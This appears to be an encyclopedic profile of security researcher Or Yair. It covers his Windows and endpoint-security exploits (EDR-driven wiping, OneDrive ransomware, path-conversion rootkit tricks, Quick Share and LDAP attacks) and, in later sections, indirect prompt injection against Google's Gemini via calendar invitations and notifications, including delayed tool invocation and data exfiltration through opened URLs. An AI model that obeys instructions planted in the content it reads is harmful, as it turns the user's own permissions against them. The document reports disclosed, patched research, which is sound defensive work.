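# Or Yair's security research, from Windows vulnerabilities to AI assistants

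## Or Yair's training, his employer and how he works

Or Yair is a security researcher who leads a team at SafeBreach, a company that sells simulated cyberattacks for organisations to test their defences. He looks for flaws in widely used software, reports them to the makers and then explains them in public. From 2022 he worked mostly on Windows and the security products that protect it. In 2025 he, the security researcher Ben Nassi and the doctoral student Stav Cohen showed that a calendar invitation could hijack Gemini, Google's AI assistant. In June 2026 he published a second attack on Gemini that used ordinary phone notifications.

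An assistant of this kind reads a person's messages and appointments, many of which other people wrote. It can also act for that person by opening a website, joining a video call or switching on a boiler. Yair's recent work examines what a stranger can do by writing some of the text that the assistant reads. The work has drawn interest outside the security industry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists the notification attack in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). Software wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD says the monitor's contents are not its official view, so the listing is evidence only of attention.

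### From the army to a research team

In *Aikido*, a slide deck for the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2022, Yair introduced himself as "Security Researcher" at SafeBreach, with five years in cyber security "starting in the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces). That puts his start at about 2017. He had worked on Linux, on embedded systems (the computers inside other devices) and a little on Android, and had spent two years on Windows internals, the parts of the operating system that programs rely on but users rarely see. Eight months later, in *One Drive. Double Agent*, Yair (2023) gave the same title and counted six years in security and three on Windows.

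Yair was a Security Researcher when he gave the OneDrive talk on 10 August 2023. Within a year, his title had changed to "Security Research Team Lead". It appears in the slides from SafeBreach (2024) at Troopers, a German security conference, and again in SafeBreach (2024), the 7 August 2024 announcement of that summer's talks. A company release from April 2024 calls him only a fellow researcher of his boss, which is too vague to narrow the date of the change.

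He has kept the post since. Black Hat's *QuickShell* (2025), the page for a webinar that October, lists him as team lead with seven years' experience, which is slightly low if the count of five in 2022 was right. The latest dated reference is from June 2026, when TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* gave him the same title. His team is part of SafeBreach Labs, the company's research arm, which Tomer Bar heads. InfoconDB's *Tomer Bar*, an entry in a database of conference talks, says Bar previously ran research groups for the Israeli government and led research on endpoint malware at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

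### What SafeBreach sells

Guy Bejerano and Itzik Kotler founded SafeBreach in 2014 and were still its chief executive and chief technology officer ten years later. Their product, which the industry calls breach and attack simulation, repeatedly runs imitation attacks against a customer's own defences and records which ones get through.

One of the defences under test is endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches a computer and uses high privileges to remove threats. It can delete an infected file even from a folder that only an administrator may change. A bank may pay for an EDR product for years without learning that it is badly configured, which a harmless imitation of a real attack would reveal. SafeBreach (2025) said that its library, the Hacker's Playbook, contained more than 30,000 attacks, and promised to add new ones within 24 hours of critical alerts from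 the US government's cybersecurity team and the FBI.

SafeBreach's own research gives it something its competitors lack, unlike government alerts, which any of them can read. In August 2023 SafeBreach (2023) introduced "Original Attacks", tests that only it sells, built from the work its researchers were presenting that month, including Yair's OneDrive talk. The next spring, SafeBreach (2024) quoted Kotler on the value of "developing new threats that are unknown to the cybersecurity community" and turning them into attack content for customers. The knowledge itself is often free. Yair announced in his 2022 slides that he would put the code of his demonstration tool on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, right after the talk. Customers presumably pay for the convenience of a ready-made test inside a product they already run.

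The talks also advertise the company. For Black Hat 2023, SafeBreach promoted Yair's session on the same web page as its exhibition booth, an invitation-only bourbon tasting and several parties. SafeBreach (2025) combined product news and the Labs talks in one announcement. SafeBreach's webinar *One Drive, Double Agent* (2024) reused Yair's OneDrive talk fifteen months after he first gave it. Even SafeBreach's technical write-up of the 2026 Gemini attack, *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), ends by inviting readers to book a conversation with a company expert.

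Bejerano has said the research aims to protect customers and educate the community, and there is no reason to doubt that it does both. But SafeBreach also gains when a finding sounds major, and it tends to describe findings that way. It billed the OneDrive attack as "fully undetectable" ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment). Such a label is accurate only until security vendors update their products, and many did so quickly. Paul Wagenseil, reporting on the talk for the trade publication SC Media, wrote that most of the EDR makers Yair had contacted about one of his techniques had updated their software. The findings that deserve the most weight are those that someone outside SafeBreach has confirmed, usually the affected product's vendor.

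### From a flaw to a conference stage

That confirmation comes through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes only after the vendor has had time to fix it. When the flaw is discovered, it is a zero-day, meaning that the vendor has no fix for it. Once the vendor acknowledges it, the flaw normally receives a CVE, a public identifier that customers can use to check whether they run an affected version.

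Yair followed this procedure before his first Black Hat talk, in December 2022. He had found that an ordinary user could make six security products delete things the user had no right to delete. Microsoft told him that its fix had passed testing and proposed disclosing the flaw as CVE-2022-37971 on 11 October, the date of its monthly security updates. Gen, which makes the antivirus products Avast and AVG, released a corrected version on 20 October, pushed it to users automatically and wished him luck with the presentation. Trend Micro issued a hotfix. The flaws received three CVE identifiers, with severity scores of 7.1, 7.3 and 5.6 out of 10 (two high, one medium).

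Yair's slides listed no CVE yet for the sixth product, from SentinelOne, and gave its fixed version as "TBD". The tool he was about to publish worked against that product. SentinelOne may have been days from a fix, but that isn't clear from the slides. Publishing working code lets defenders test their own systems and puts pressure on a slow vendor, but the code is just as useful to an attacker. Coordinated disclosure largely leaves it to the researcher to weigh those benefits against the risk.

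Vendors also disagree with researchers about what counts as a flaw. In *MagicDot*, his slides on hiding malware in Windows, Yair (2024) reproduced a reply that one group of his techniques was "not a security vulnerability", partly because an attacker could use them only after breaking into the machine. He presented them anyway. A few of the EDR makers he contacted in 2023 did not respond.

The Gemini case followed this procedure less closely. Yair reported the notification attack on 17 August 2025 to Google's Vulnerability Reward Program, which accepts reports of flaws from outside researchers. Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days later, that it had mitigated the attack by improving its content classifier, a filter that tries to recognise malicious text. SafeBreach published in June 2026, more than six months after that. As The Hacker News noted, the company lists no CVE for the issue,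 and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in the wild. Google made the change on its own servers, so users had no update to install and no version number to check. Outsiders have to rely on Google and Yair to know whether the problem is gone.

The last step is presenting the research at a conference. Black Hat, founded in 1997, is a commercial series of security events in the United States, Europe and Asia. Its main research talks are the Briefings, which Black Hat's *Briefings Overview, CPEs & Slides* (2025) describes as vendor-neutral. Black Hat (2026) announced over 100 peer-reviewed Briefings and over 120 sponsored sessions for its Las Vegas event in August 2026, so someone who "spoke at Black Hat" may have given either kind of talk. SafeBreach gave both kinds in 2025, with a product presentation in a Business Hall theatre and research talks by Yair and his colleagues.

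DEF CON is a hacker convention, older and less formal than Black Hat, that overlaps with it in Las Vegas each August and includes semi-independent "villages" devoted to particular subjects. Researchers often give the same talk at both, as Yair, Nassi and Cohen did with the calendar attack on 6 and 10 August 2025. In *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), a study of the two events, the security company Semgrep found that Black Hat had filmed 101 of 110 Briefings but took seven months to put them on YouTube, while about two thirds of the DEF CON programme never became available afterwards. Much of the lasting record is therefore slides and company write-ups.

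### Contradicting assumptions

Yair's entry in the same talk database, InfoconDB's *Or "oryair1999" Yair*, describes him as someone who "enjoys contradicting assumptions" and regards creativity as a key skill for research. Speakers' biographies are also promotional, but his slides support this description. For the 2022 talk, he reviewed the known methods used by wipers, which are malware that erases data. He noticed that the wiper itself deleted the data in every case, and asked what would happen if it did not have to. The EDR on the computer could already delete almost any file.

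Yair was looking for what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. An EDR is a confused deputy if an ordinary user can mislead it about which file is the threat, so that it removes a vital system file. Yair concluded that attackers might prefer to target security products because of their high privileges. By August 2023 he had broadened this lesson, saying of the OneDrive research that "absolutely no process should be inherently trusted" and calling for a clearer separation between features that give access and features that provide security.

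Yair's research does not always follow an orderly path from a "what if" question. He and his colleague Shmuel Cohen studied Quick Share, Google's tool for sending files between devices, and began by building a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until it breaks. The fuzzer caused crashes, but they could not exploit them. They then looked for logic errors, where software runs as written but follows the wrong rules, and wished they had done so sooner. In the end, they found ten vulnerabilities.

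Yair could not see Gemini's code. When a technique he had used before failed on every attempt, he varied his requests, watched which ones Gemini carried out, and inferred how Google's new check "probably functioned". A successful bypass proves that the defence has a hole, but his explanation of why remains an educated guess until Google publishes the design.

### From security software to assistants

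After EDR, Yair turned to a different sort of deputy, Gemini. Gemini is an assistant powered by a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. The model reads a user's data and operates software for the user. A driver might ask it aloud to read out the new messages on a phone. Gemini acts by calling functions known as tools, such as the one that opens a motorised window through Google Home.

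The model's next action depends on its context, which is the text available to it at that moment. When the driver asks for new messages, the text of each notification enters the context and stays there alongside the driver's own requests. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads and the model then follows them. In one of Yair's demonstrations, an attacker's WhatsApp message led Gemini to announce a fake message from the victim's manager. The attacker can do this without access to the phone or the account, as long as they can make a notification appear.

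The sender of that message has no right to open the victim's windows, but Gemini does, which makes it a classic confused deputy. This kind of confusion is harder to prevent than an EDR's, though. A programmer can write an exact check to stop an EDR from deleting the wrong file. But a language model receives both its user's request and a stranger's message as text in its context, and no comparably exact test separates the two.

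## Windows and endpoint-security research, 2022 to 2025

### Aikido

In 2022, Yair turned six security products against the computers they ran on. None of the six had an exact check of that kind. He began the work in the middle of the year with the aim of "creating a next-generation wiper", according to *Next-Gen*, an Infosecurity Magazine interview with him. Wipers were in the news because of the war in Ukraine, where one called AcidRain had shut down thousands of satellite modems on 24 February. Yair named his project Aikido, after the martial art that uses an opponent's strength against them.

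When a file is deleted, Windows marks its index entry as free but leaves the contents on the disk, where recovery software can often find them until new data overwrites them. Wipers therefore overwrite the contents or write directly to the drive. In his written account of the project, Yair points out that these methods need administrator rights to destroy anything important (SafeBreach, 2022). They also expose the wiper's activity to any software that monitors running programs. Yair wanted a wiper that avoided both problems.

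Security software can delete files that its user cannot, because malware could otherwise hide wherever the user had no right to delete, such as in a system folder. Anyone who can save a file can trigger a deletion by saving a malicious one, which many products delete automatically by default. Yair had to find a way to redirect that deletion to a different file.

He first considered adding malicious content to the file he wanted to destroy. That would require permission to write to the file, and to a monitoring program it would look much like the overwriting that ordinary wipers do. He then considered using a link, a file system entry that redirects programs to another location. By default, Windows lets only administrators create symbolic links, the best-known kind, because attackers have often abused them. However, any user can create a junction, a similar link for folders.

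A security product detects a threat at a certain path and shortly afterwards deletes whatever it finds there. If a folder in that path becomes a junction in the meantime, the path leads somewhere else. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Yair put a malicious file in a folder of his own and planned to swap in a junction between detection and deletion, so that the product would delete a vital system file instead.

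Yair's first attempts failed. Some products took control of the malicious file as soon as it appeared, which kept him from removing the folder around it to make way for the junction. Others let him remove the folder but then detected that the threat no longer existed and deleted nothing.

Yair solved both problems by delaying the deletion. A Windows program can prevent other programs from deleting a file it has open, so he kept the malicious file open. The security products then asked for a restart to finish the removal, which gave him time to put the junction in place. After the restart, the deletion ran from a saved list of paths, with no check that each path still led to the original threat.

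SentinelOne's product used the list that Windows keeps for postponed deletions, while Microsoft Defender kept its own list. Both products followed the junction. Only an administrator can add an entry to the Windows list, but SentinelOne's product had that right and used it on the attacker's behalf, which made it a confused deputy.

Yair tested 11 products and found six vulnerable. His 2022 slides list the other five as Palo Alto XDR, Cylance, CrowdStrike, McAfee and BitDefender. He could not make those five postpone a deletion, but he thought they would probably prove vulnerable if someone found a way to do it. His tests are therefore weak evidence that the five were safe.

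| Vulnerable product | CVE and severity | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender; Defender for Endpoint | CVE-2022-37971 (7.1) | Malware Protection Engine 1.1.19700.2 |
| Avast Antivirus; AVG Antivirus | CVE-2022-4173 (7.3) | 22.10 |
| Trend Micro Apex One | CVE-2022-45797 (5.6) | Hotfix 23573 |
| SentinelOne | None | Agent 22.3 |

The two Microsoft products share one CVE because they use the same engine for deletion. In both, Yair could delete only whole directories, not individual files. This limit made little difference for a wiper, which does not need to leave neighbouring files intact.

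He built a demonstration wiper for the SentinelOne and Microsoft products, where the attack worked most consistently. It ran without administrator rights, emptied an administrator's folders and left the computer unable to start. It used a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a threat for testing, rather than real malware. After the restart it filled the disk with random data several times, and two popular recovery programs could not restore the files. SafeBreach also said the attack could affect "hundreds of millions of endpoints". That figure presumably reflects how many computers ran the affected products, and an attacker would still have needed to get a program onto each one.

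Yair had reported the flaws in July and August 2022. SentinelOne's fix was still missing from his slides that December but appears in the updated set he presented in 2024 at BlueHat IL, Microsoft's security conference in Israel. He also added a warning to programmers that any privileged program that uses the Windows list to postpone a deletion is vulnerable if an ordinary user can control the path.

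### OneDrive as ransomware

Ransomware has to change many files, and security products look for unfamiliar programs that do so. "I figured I needed a double-agent program," Yair told Wagenseil at Black Hat USA in August 2023. He chose the OneDrive client, which syncs files between a computer and Microsoft's cloud storage. Microsoft had included it with every version of Windows since 2013 and recommended it as protection against ransomware.

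The attack begins after an intruder has run a small program on the victim's computer, with only the victim's ordinary rights. The program puts junctions in the OneDrive folder, which make the client also synchronise files stored elsewhere on the disk. It also looks for an access token, a piece of data that proves to Microsoft's servers that its holder has logged in. Yair was "shocked" to find that OneDrive wrote this token to its log files, where any program the user ran could read it.

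The program then uploads the token to the victim's OneDrive account and shares it with the attacker, so that even this theft looks like normal use. The attacker encrypts the cloud copies from another computer. The OneDrive client then replaces the files on the victim's disk with the encrypted versions.

OneDrive keeps 500 earlier versions of each file, which should have let the victim recover their files. But emptying the recycle bin destroys the earlier versions of any file in it. Emptying the bin on the web required a credential that Yair did not have, but the Android app's interface accepted the stolen token. The same token let him switch off the emails that warn of mass deletions and ransomware.

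None of the five EDR products Yair tested (Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, CrowdStrike Falcon, Palo Alto Cortex XDR, SentinelOne XDR and Cybereason) detected the encryption. OneDrive was the only program changing files, and its activity triggered no alarm even when it encrypted the decoy files that some products plant to catch ransomware. An additional stage deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps on the computer, but it worked against two of the five products and only if the victim was an administrator. To get past SentinelOne, Yair replaced a minor OneDrive component with his own program, which SentinelOne treated as safe because of its name and location.

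Microsoft rated two of Yair's reports "important" and stopped OneDrive from writing the token into its logs, but issued no CVE. As a result of the change, his demonstration tool works only with older versions of the client. His colleague Ariel Gamrian had also found the token in the running client's memory, and cleaning up the logs would not remove it from there.

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Cybereason changed their products. SentinelOne did not reply directly, but its programme for outside reports answered that there did not "appear to be any security implications". Controlled Folder Access, a Windows feature that stops untrusted programs from changing protected folders, still trusted OneDrive, a problem Yair listed as "Not Fixed" in the conference slides. By the Troopers conference in 2024, he had extended the research to Google Drive.

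### MagicDot

At Black Hat Asia in April 2024, Yair presented research on how Windows converts file paths, a process that almost every program relies on. A program normally refers to a file by an old style of path, which Windows converts to an internal form before it opens the file. The conversion drops any dots at the end of a file or folder name and any spaces at the end of the whole path, but the disk can store names that end this way. If a folder holds a file called "report" and another called "report." with a final dot, a normal program that asks for the second will get the first.

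Microsoft had left this behaviour alone for years so that old software would keep working, and James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, had already documented it. Yair wanted to know whether this known and apparently harmless quirk could do damage.

Yair first used it to hide programs and files. Malware that hides itself or other files is called a rootkit, and it usually needs administrator rights because it must interfere with the programs that would reveal it. Yair's method did not interfere with those programs. He gave a malicious program a path that Windows converted into the path of a genuine system file, and Task Manager then showed the program as signed by Microsoft. He could also hide files inside a ZIP archive from File Explorer and create files that normal programs could neither read nor delete.

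Yair's write-up for SafeBreach traces three vulnerabilities to the same conversion:

- The most serious, CVE-2023-36396, was in the code that unpacks archive formats newly supported by Windows, such as RAR and 7z. Two names that differed only by a dot could trick it into writing a file outside the chosen folder, including a program that would run when the user next logged in. The victim had to unpack the archive on a computer that allowed the user to create symbolic links, which Windows does not do by default.
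- CVE-2023-32054 let an ordinary user plant false contents in the saved version of a protected folder. An administrator who later restored that version would write the attacker's data into the real files.
- A third flaw has no CVE. An administrator who tried to delete a specially named folder would delete the folder that contained it.

Microsoft fixed the first two, which had severity scores of 7.8 and 7.3. It confirmed the third but said only that it would consider a fix in a future version. Dark Reading's *'MagicDot' Windows Weakness Allows Unprivileged Rootkit Activity* (2024) counted four vulnerabilities related to the issue. The fourth, CVE-2023-42757, let a program with a very long name crash Process Explorer, a Microsoft tool for inspecting running programs. Yair says it has nothing to do with dots or spaces. Microsoft fixed it too.

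Microsoft declined to count the concealment techniques as vulnerabilities because they require an earlier break-in, which is a reasonable way to decide what needs an urgent patch. Yair answered that attackers with a foothold and weak privileges are very common, and that defenders wrongly assume such attackers cannot hide. Microsoft also left the path conversion unchanged, so Yair warned that more flaws of this kind probably remained. He advised programmers to use the internal form of paths, which avoids the conversion.

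### QuickShell

Yair soon tried the trick on Google's Quick Share while examining it with Shmuel Cohen, who had earlier helped him test Aikido. Google had released a Windows version in 2023, and SafeBreach's *Sharing is caring about an RCE attack chain on Quick Share* quotes Google's plan to have PC makers such as LG preinstall it. A file name made of dots caused Quick Share to open a folder as though it were a file. This crashed the program but gave the attacker nothing more.

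Nine of the ten flaws they found were in the Windows version of Quick Share, and one was in the Android version. Six could only crash the program or leave it stuck in a loop. The most useful flaw let a sender transmit a file without the recipient's consent. Quick Share normally asks the recipient to accept a file before the sender transmits it, but the code that received the file did not check that anyone had accepted. The file would arrive in the Downloads folder even on a device that took files only from its owner's contacts.

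Remote code execution, the ability to run a program on someone else's computer, still required the victim to open the file. At DEF CON in August 2024, Shmuel Cohen and Yair showed how to achieve it by getting the victim to open what looked like their own download.

Their attack first forces the victim's computer onto a Wi-Fi network that the attacker runs. Quick Share would normally reconnect the computer to its old network after about 30 seconds, so the attacker crashes the app to keep the computer on the hostile network. A scheduled task restarts Quick Share within 15 minutes, and the next stage of the attack can then begin.

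Encryption hides the contents of the victim's web traffic from the attacker, but not the names of the sites or the amount of data. If the victim visits the download page for a well-known program and then receives 95 megabytes, the size of its installer, the attacker can guess which file it was. Just before the download finishes, the attacker uses the consent flaw to send a malicious file with the same name.

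When the researchers first tried this, Chrome overwrote their file with the genuine one. They then used another minor flaw they had found, which made Quick Share open the same file repeatedly and kept Chrome from replacing it. Chrome reported a successful download, and clicking it ran the attacker's program.

According to Black Hat, the chain used five of the ten flaws. Cohen and Yair demonstrated it in full, though an attacker would have to be near the victim and wait for a download they could recognise. They had reported the flaws in January 2024, together with a bug in Chrome. Google fixed all ten Quick Share flaws, issued CVE-2024-38271 and CVE-2024-38272, and said it knew of no attacks that had used them. Without the crash, the attacker would have lost the connection after half a minute, though a developer might reasonably give such a bug the lowest priority.

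### LDAPNightmare and Win-DDoS

Shahak Morag, a research lead at SafeBreach, joined Yair for two projects on domain controllers, the servers that manage logins and permissions across an organisation's Windows network. Other computers query them through the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). On 10 December 2024, Microsoft announced fixes for two LDAP flaws that another researcher, Yuki Chen, had discovered. CVE-2024-49112 could allow remote code execution and had a severity score of 9.8, while CVE-2024-49113 could crash a server. No one had published a working demonstration of how to exploit either flaw.

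In *LDAPNightmare*, Yair and Morag (2025) provided one for the second flaw on 1 January. Without logging in, an attacker sends a request that makes the server look up a domain the attacker owns. For this lookup, the server acts as a client and queries the attacker's machine. LDAP allows that machine to reply with a referral, which directs the client to a different server. The malformed referral in this attack includes a number that the unpatched code uses to look up a table entry without checking that the entry exists. The code then reads from an invalid address, and Windows crashes and restarts.

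They crashed a domain controller running Windows Server 2022 and an ordinary server running Windows Server 2019. They believed that every unpatched version was vulnerable if the target's DNS server could reach the internet, and they confirmed that Microsoft's patch stopped the attack. They also tried to exploit the more dangerous flaw but had not succeeded when they published.

Within a day of the release, Bonhomme (2025) noted confusion between the two identifiers in *PoC LDAPNightmare*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. Criminals also took advantage of the interest in the exploit. Trend Micro found a fake copy that lured security researchers into running a program to steal their information.

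The follow-up work examined why the server had been so easy to mislead. Programmers expect a client to choose which server it contacts, so their client code tends to trust the reply. CSO Online's *Win-DDoS* quotes the researchers' explanation that, if an outsider can choose the server, the client code "trusts us more than remote server code probably would".

Yair and Morag presented the results at DEF CON on 10 August 2025, the same day as the Gemini talk there. Their main technique, Win-DDoS, uses domain controllers for a distributed denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic from many computers. The attacker again makes a controller send a query, but now replies with a long list of referrals that all lead to the victim. The controller follows them one by one, contacting the victim each time. The attacker does not need a password for the controller or any malware on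 it.

They also found four flaws that could crash Windows computers. An attacker could exploit three of them without logging in, and each of these had a severity score of 7.5. Any user with an account on the network could exploit the fourth, which scored 5.7. One cause was that Windows set no limit on the length of a referral list and kept the whole list in memory while it worked. The Hacker News (2025) dates Microsoft's fixes to May, June and July 2025, and Help Net Security's *Win-DDoS* dates them to April, June and July. CSO Online reported that three flaws were still unpatched, but the other two sources say Microsoft had patched all four before the talk. The Hacker News gives no separate CVE for the redirection that makes Win-DDoS possible, although the talk's abstract in InfoconDB's *Win-DoS Epidemic* counts it as a fifth vulnerability.

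The researchers estimated that Win-DDoS could harness "tens of thousands" of domain controllers exposed to the internet. Nobody has demonstrated an attack on that scale, and trying one on other people's servers would be illegal.

An outside test suggests that each server would contribute less than the headline number implies. Corero's *Win-DDoS Under the Microscope* describes a laboratory test of the attack with one domain controller and a list of 100 referrals. The controller contacted the victim 100 times, as expected, but finished each attempt before starting the next. When the victim's server accepted the connections, the whole list produced only 500 packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The attacker could lengthen the list but not speed up the controller.

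Corero concluded that an extremely intense flood was unlikely, but that many controllers together could still cause prolonged disruption. Its doubts are more credible because it sells protection against such attacks and would have gained more from finding a greater danger. It tested only one controller, so it could not measure what thousands would do at once. It knew of no real attack that had used the technique.

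## The work with Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen on Gemini, 2025

Yair, Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen presented their calendar attack on Gemini at DEF CON two and a half hours before the Win-DDoS talk. The attack needed only a few sentences of English, whereas most of Yair's Windows attacks began with a program on the victim's computer.

### Promptware

Nassi and Cohen had already studied attacks on AI applications. In 2024, they and Ron Bitton described Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI-powered applications through malicious prompts. Nassi, who joined the engineering faculty of Tel Aviv University in 2025, won a Pwnie Award, a hacker community prize, in 2023 for breaking encryption using video footage. Cohen, who is at the Technion in Haifa, studies systems that combine generative AI with physical devices.

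Neither the three researchers' paper nor SafeBreach's announcement of their talks explains how Yair came to work with Nassi and Cohen or who did which part.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair call their subject promptware, meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware. On the project's website, they distinguish it from two terms often used for the same thing. Indirect prompt injection is a way of delivering promptware, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules, is a technique promptware may use once it arrives. The term promptware covers the whole attack, including its effect on the victim.

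In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) argued against the view, which they thought was common in the security industry, that attacks on AI systems are too academic to matter. They traced this view to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which attackers fooled models with changes to pictures too slight for a person to notice. Those attacks typically required access to the model's internals, expensive processors and specialist training. Attacking an assistant that follows instructions in ordinary language requires none of these. They hoped to change minds about AI security, as a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee had about car security in 2015.

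### How the invitation works

The attacker has to know the victim's email address. They send a meeting invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the meeting before the victim responds.

The attack takes effect only when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The title of the attacker's event then enters Gemini's context with the other event titles, and Gemini follows the instructions in it, using the permissions the user has already granted.

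An email's subject line or a shared document's name can carry the same kind of text, and the victim may never see it. In *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, a report from the Black Hat talk, Witts (2025) says that the instruction in the smart-home attacks was behind the calendar's "show more" button.

Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. The victim only has to do something that many people do several times a day. The researchers named the method a Targeted Promptware Attack because the attacker picks both the victim and the result in advance. Sending it to a thousand more people would take little extra work.

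### Why separate agents did not stop it

Gemini divides its work among agents, each with its own tools. One agent handles the calendar, another email and another Google Home. A central language model, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the steps and calls the agents. Agents cannot start one another or share their context, and each returns only its output to the orchestrator.

The weak point is the calendar agent's output. When the user asks for the week's events, the agent returns a list of event titles, one of which the attacker wrote. The calendar agent cannot open a window, but it passes the attacker's instruction to the orchestrator, which can call the agent that does.

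Google also prevented injected text from immediately triggering an unrelated agent. The researchers got around this restriction with Delayed Tool Invocation, a technique that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published on his blog, Embrace The Red. His post *Google Gemini* describes what he found in November 2023, when the assistant was still called Bard. After reading untrusted content, the assistant would call its flight and hotel tools but not the tool that opened the user's own documents. That block lasted for one turn, meaning one message from the user and the reply to it. Rehberger sent an email with a hidden instruction that applied to the user's next request. On the next turn, Gemini searched the user's files and displayed a document about cats.

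Nassi, Cohen and Yair wrote their instructions to take effect when the user says a word such as "thanks". The victim asks about the calendar, hears the answer and thanks the assistant, which then turns on the boiler. By then the system is handling a new message from its legitimate user and the block on the earlier turn has expired, but the attacker's text is still in the context.

Rehberger had reported the gap to Google, which confirmed it was tracking the issue. He thought the risk of damage was limited at the time because Gemini could do little with what it read, and warned that this risk would grow if Google added tools that could change things. Google Home is such a tool. Google had known of the underlying weakness for about fifteen months when the three researchers reported their attacks in February 2025.

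### What they made Gemini do

The researchers attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant, which runs on Gemini. They sorted the threats into five classes according to how far the attacker's influence reaches:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects only the current session. Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis and a stream of abuse in place of the week's events.
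- **Long-term memory poisoning** changes what Gemini stores about the user, so the effect carries over into later sessions. An attacker could use it to feed someone disinformation.
- **Tool misuse** turns the agent that read the malicious text against the user. The calendar agent deleted an event.
- **Automatic agent invocation** reaches a different agent. Reading the calendar led to Google Home opening a window.
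- **Automatic app invocation** reaches other apps on an Android phone. Gemini opened Zoom and streamed the victim's video to a meeting that the attacker had set up.

The app attacks could also leak data. In one demonstration, Gemini added the titles of six meetings to a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to the server at that address. The researchers used a similar method to steal an email's subject line, but not the message itself. Opening a website also revealed the phone's IP address, from which they could estimate its location.

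In the October 2025 talk *From prompt injection to Promptware*, Nassi described this work and the Morris II worm as two kinds of lateral movement, the security term for an intruder's spread from one system to the next. Morris II moves between applications on different devices, while the invitation attack stays on one device and moves from the calendar to the home controls or the camera.

The paper counts 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but the researchers did not demonstrate all of them themselves. They present phishing as something the spam demonstration would also allow, and the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft. For long-term memory, they rely on an experiment that Rehberger had already published, and say this is why they did not include one of their own. Yair's 2026 write-up for SafeBreach adds that their method had failed to make Gemini save anything to its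 long-term memory. These gaps do not affect the window, boiler and Zoom call demonstrations, all of which the researchers filmed.

For their talks, the researchers promised 15 exploits, a figure that appears in both Witts's report and the DEF CON abstract for *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). The most likely explanation is that they had two ways to start the Zoom call, by invitation and by email, and sometimes counted them separately.

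### Scoring the risk

To show that the danger was serious, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from the car industry called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It rates each threat by impact and likelihood, and a grid combines the two into a level of risk.

The impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Opening a window scores as follows:

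- 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, at the level of a computing graduate
- 3 for opportunity, because the attack can happen at any time
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
- 2 for user interaction, because the victim only has to make a common request

The total is 15 and the average is 2.5, which falls in the top band, "very likely". The authors rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in through the open window. They rate the privacy impact higher, as critical, because someone could photograph the occupant through it. A very likely attack with critical impact gives a critical risk.

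Phishing has the same critical impact, because the victim may give up passwords or card details. But it works only if the victim types them in, so its score for user interaction is 0. This lowers the average to 2.17, or "likely", and the risk to very high. Deleting an event is as easy as opening a window, but the user can restore the event, so the impact is minor.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Risk with the authors' proposed defences |
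|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 2.5 (very likely) | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | 2.17 (likely) | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Deleting an event | 2.5 (very likely) | Minor | Medium | Very low |

Most coverage repeated the result that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. In the paper's text, 10 of the 14 threats fall in that range, or 71%. Counting the two routes to the Zoom call separately would give 11 of 15, or 73%, so the same double count probably explains both discrepancies.

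That share hardly depends on the exact likelihoods. If every attack were one point harder, opening a window would fall from critical to very high, but all ten threats would still rate high or above. The share depends more on the impact ratings. Turning on the lights is rated a moderate impact, which is enough to make it a high risk, the same level as finding out where someone is. A reader who considered the lights and the boiler only a nuisance would rate 8 of the 14 threats (57%) high or above.

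Nassi, Cohen and Yair then scored the threats again, assuming an assistant had a set of defences they recommend. One would require the user's confirmation for operations that involve outside data. Another would run the user's request with and without the outside data, and ask for confirmation if the results differed. They also recommend simple fixed rules to catch suspicious text, and a confirmation whenever an agent uses a second tool.

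Two of their recommendations are to keep agents' contexts apart and to let only the orchestrator start an agent. They say Gemini already did both, so these measures alone would not have stopped the attack.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair assume that, with all the defences in place, an attacker would need a cluster of processors, doctorate-level AI expertise, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of work. The average likelihood then falls to 1.17, and no threat rates above medium. The lower ratings are a forecast about a system nobody had built, and they are fragile because the limit for "unlikely" is 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return six threats, including the window and the Zoom call, to high.

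Yair, Nassi and Cohen did all the scoring themselves and tested the attacks only on their own accounts, which was the ethical choice. They showed that each demonstrated attack could work but did not report how often it did. This omission matters because a language model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions.

The scores also leave out the victim's calendar settings. A user can accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after replying by email. The stricter options would keep a stranger's invitation off the calendar. Nassi and colleagues answer that most people probably never change the default, and that a jealous spouse or a hostile colleague is already a known sender. Both points are plausible, though the researchers did not measure how many people use each setting. The email version of the attack is a better answer because it does not depend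 on the calendar.

### Google's response

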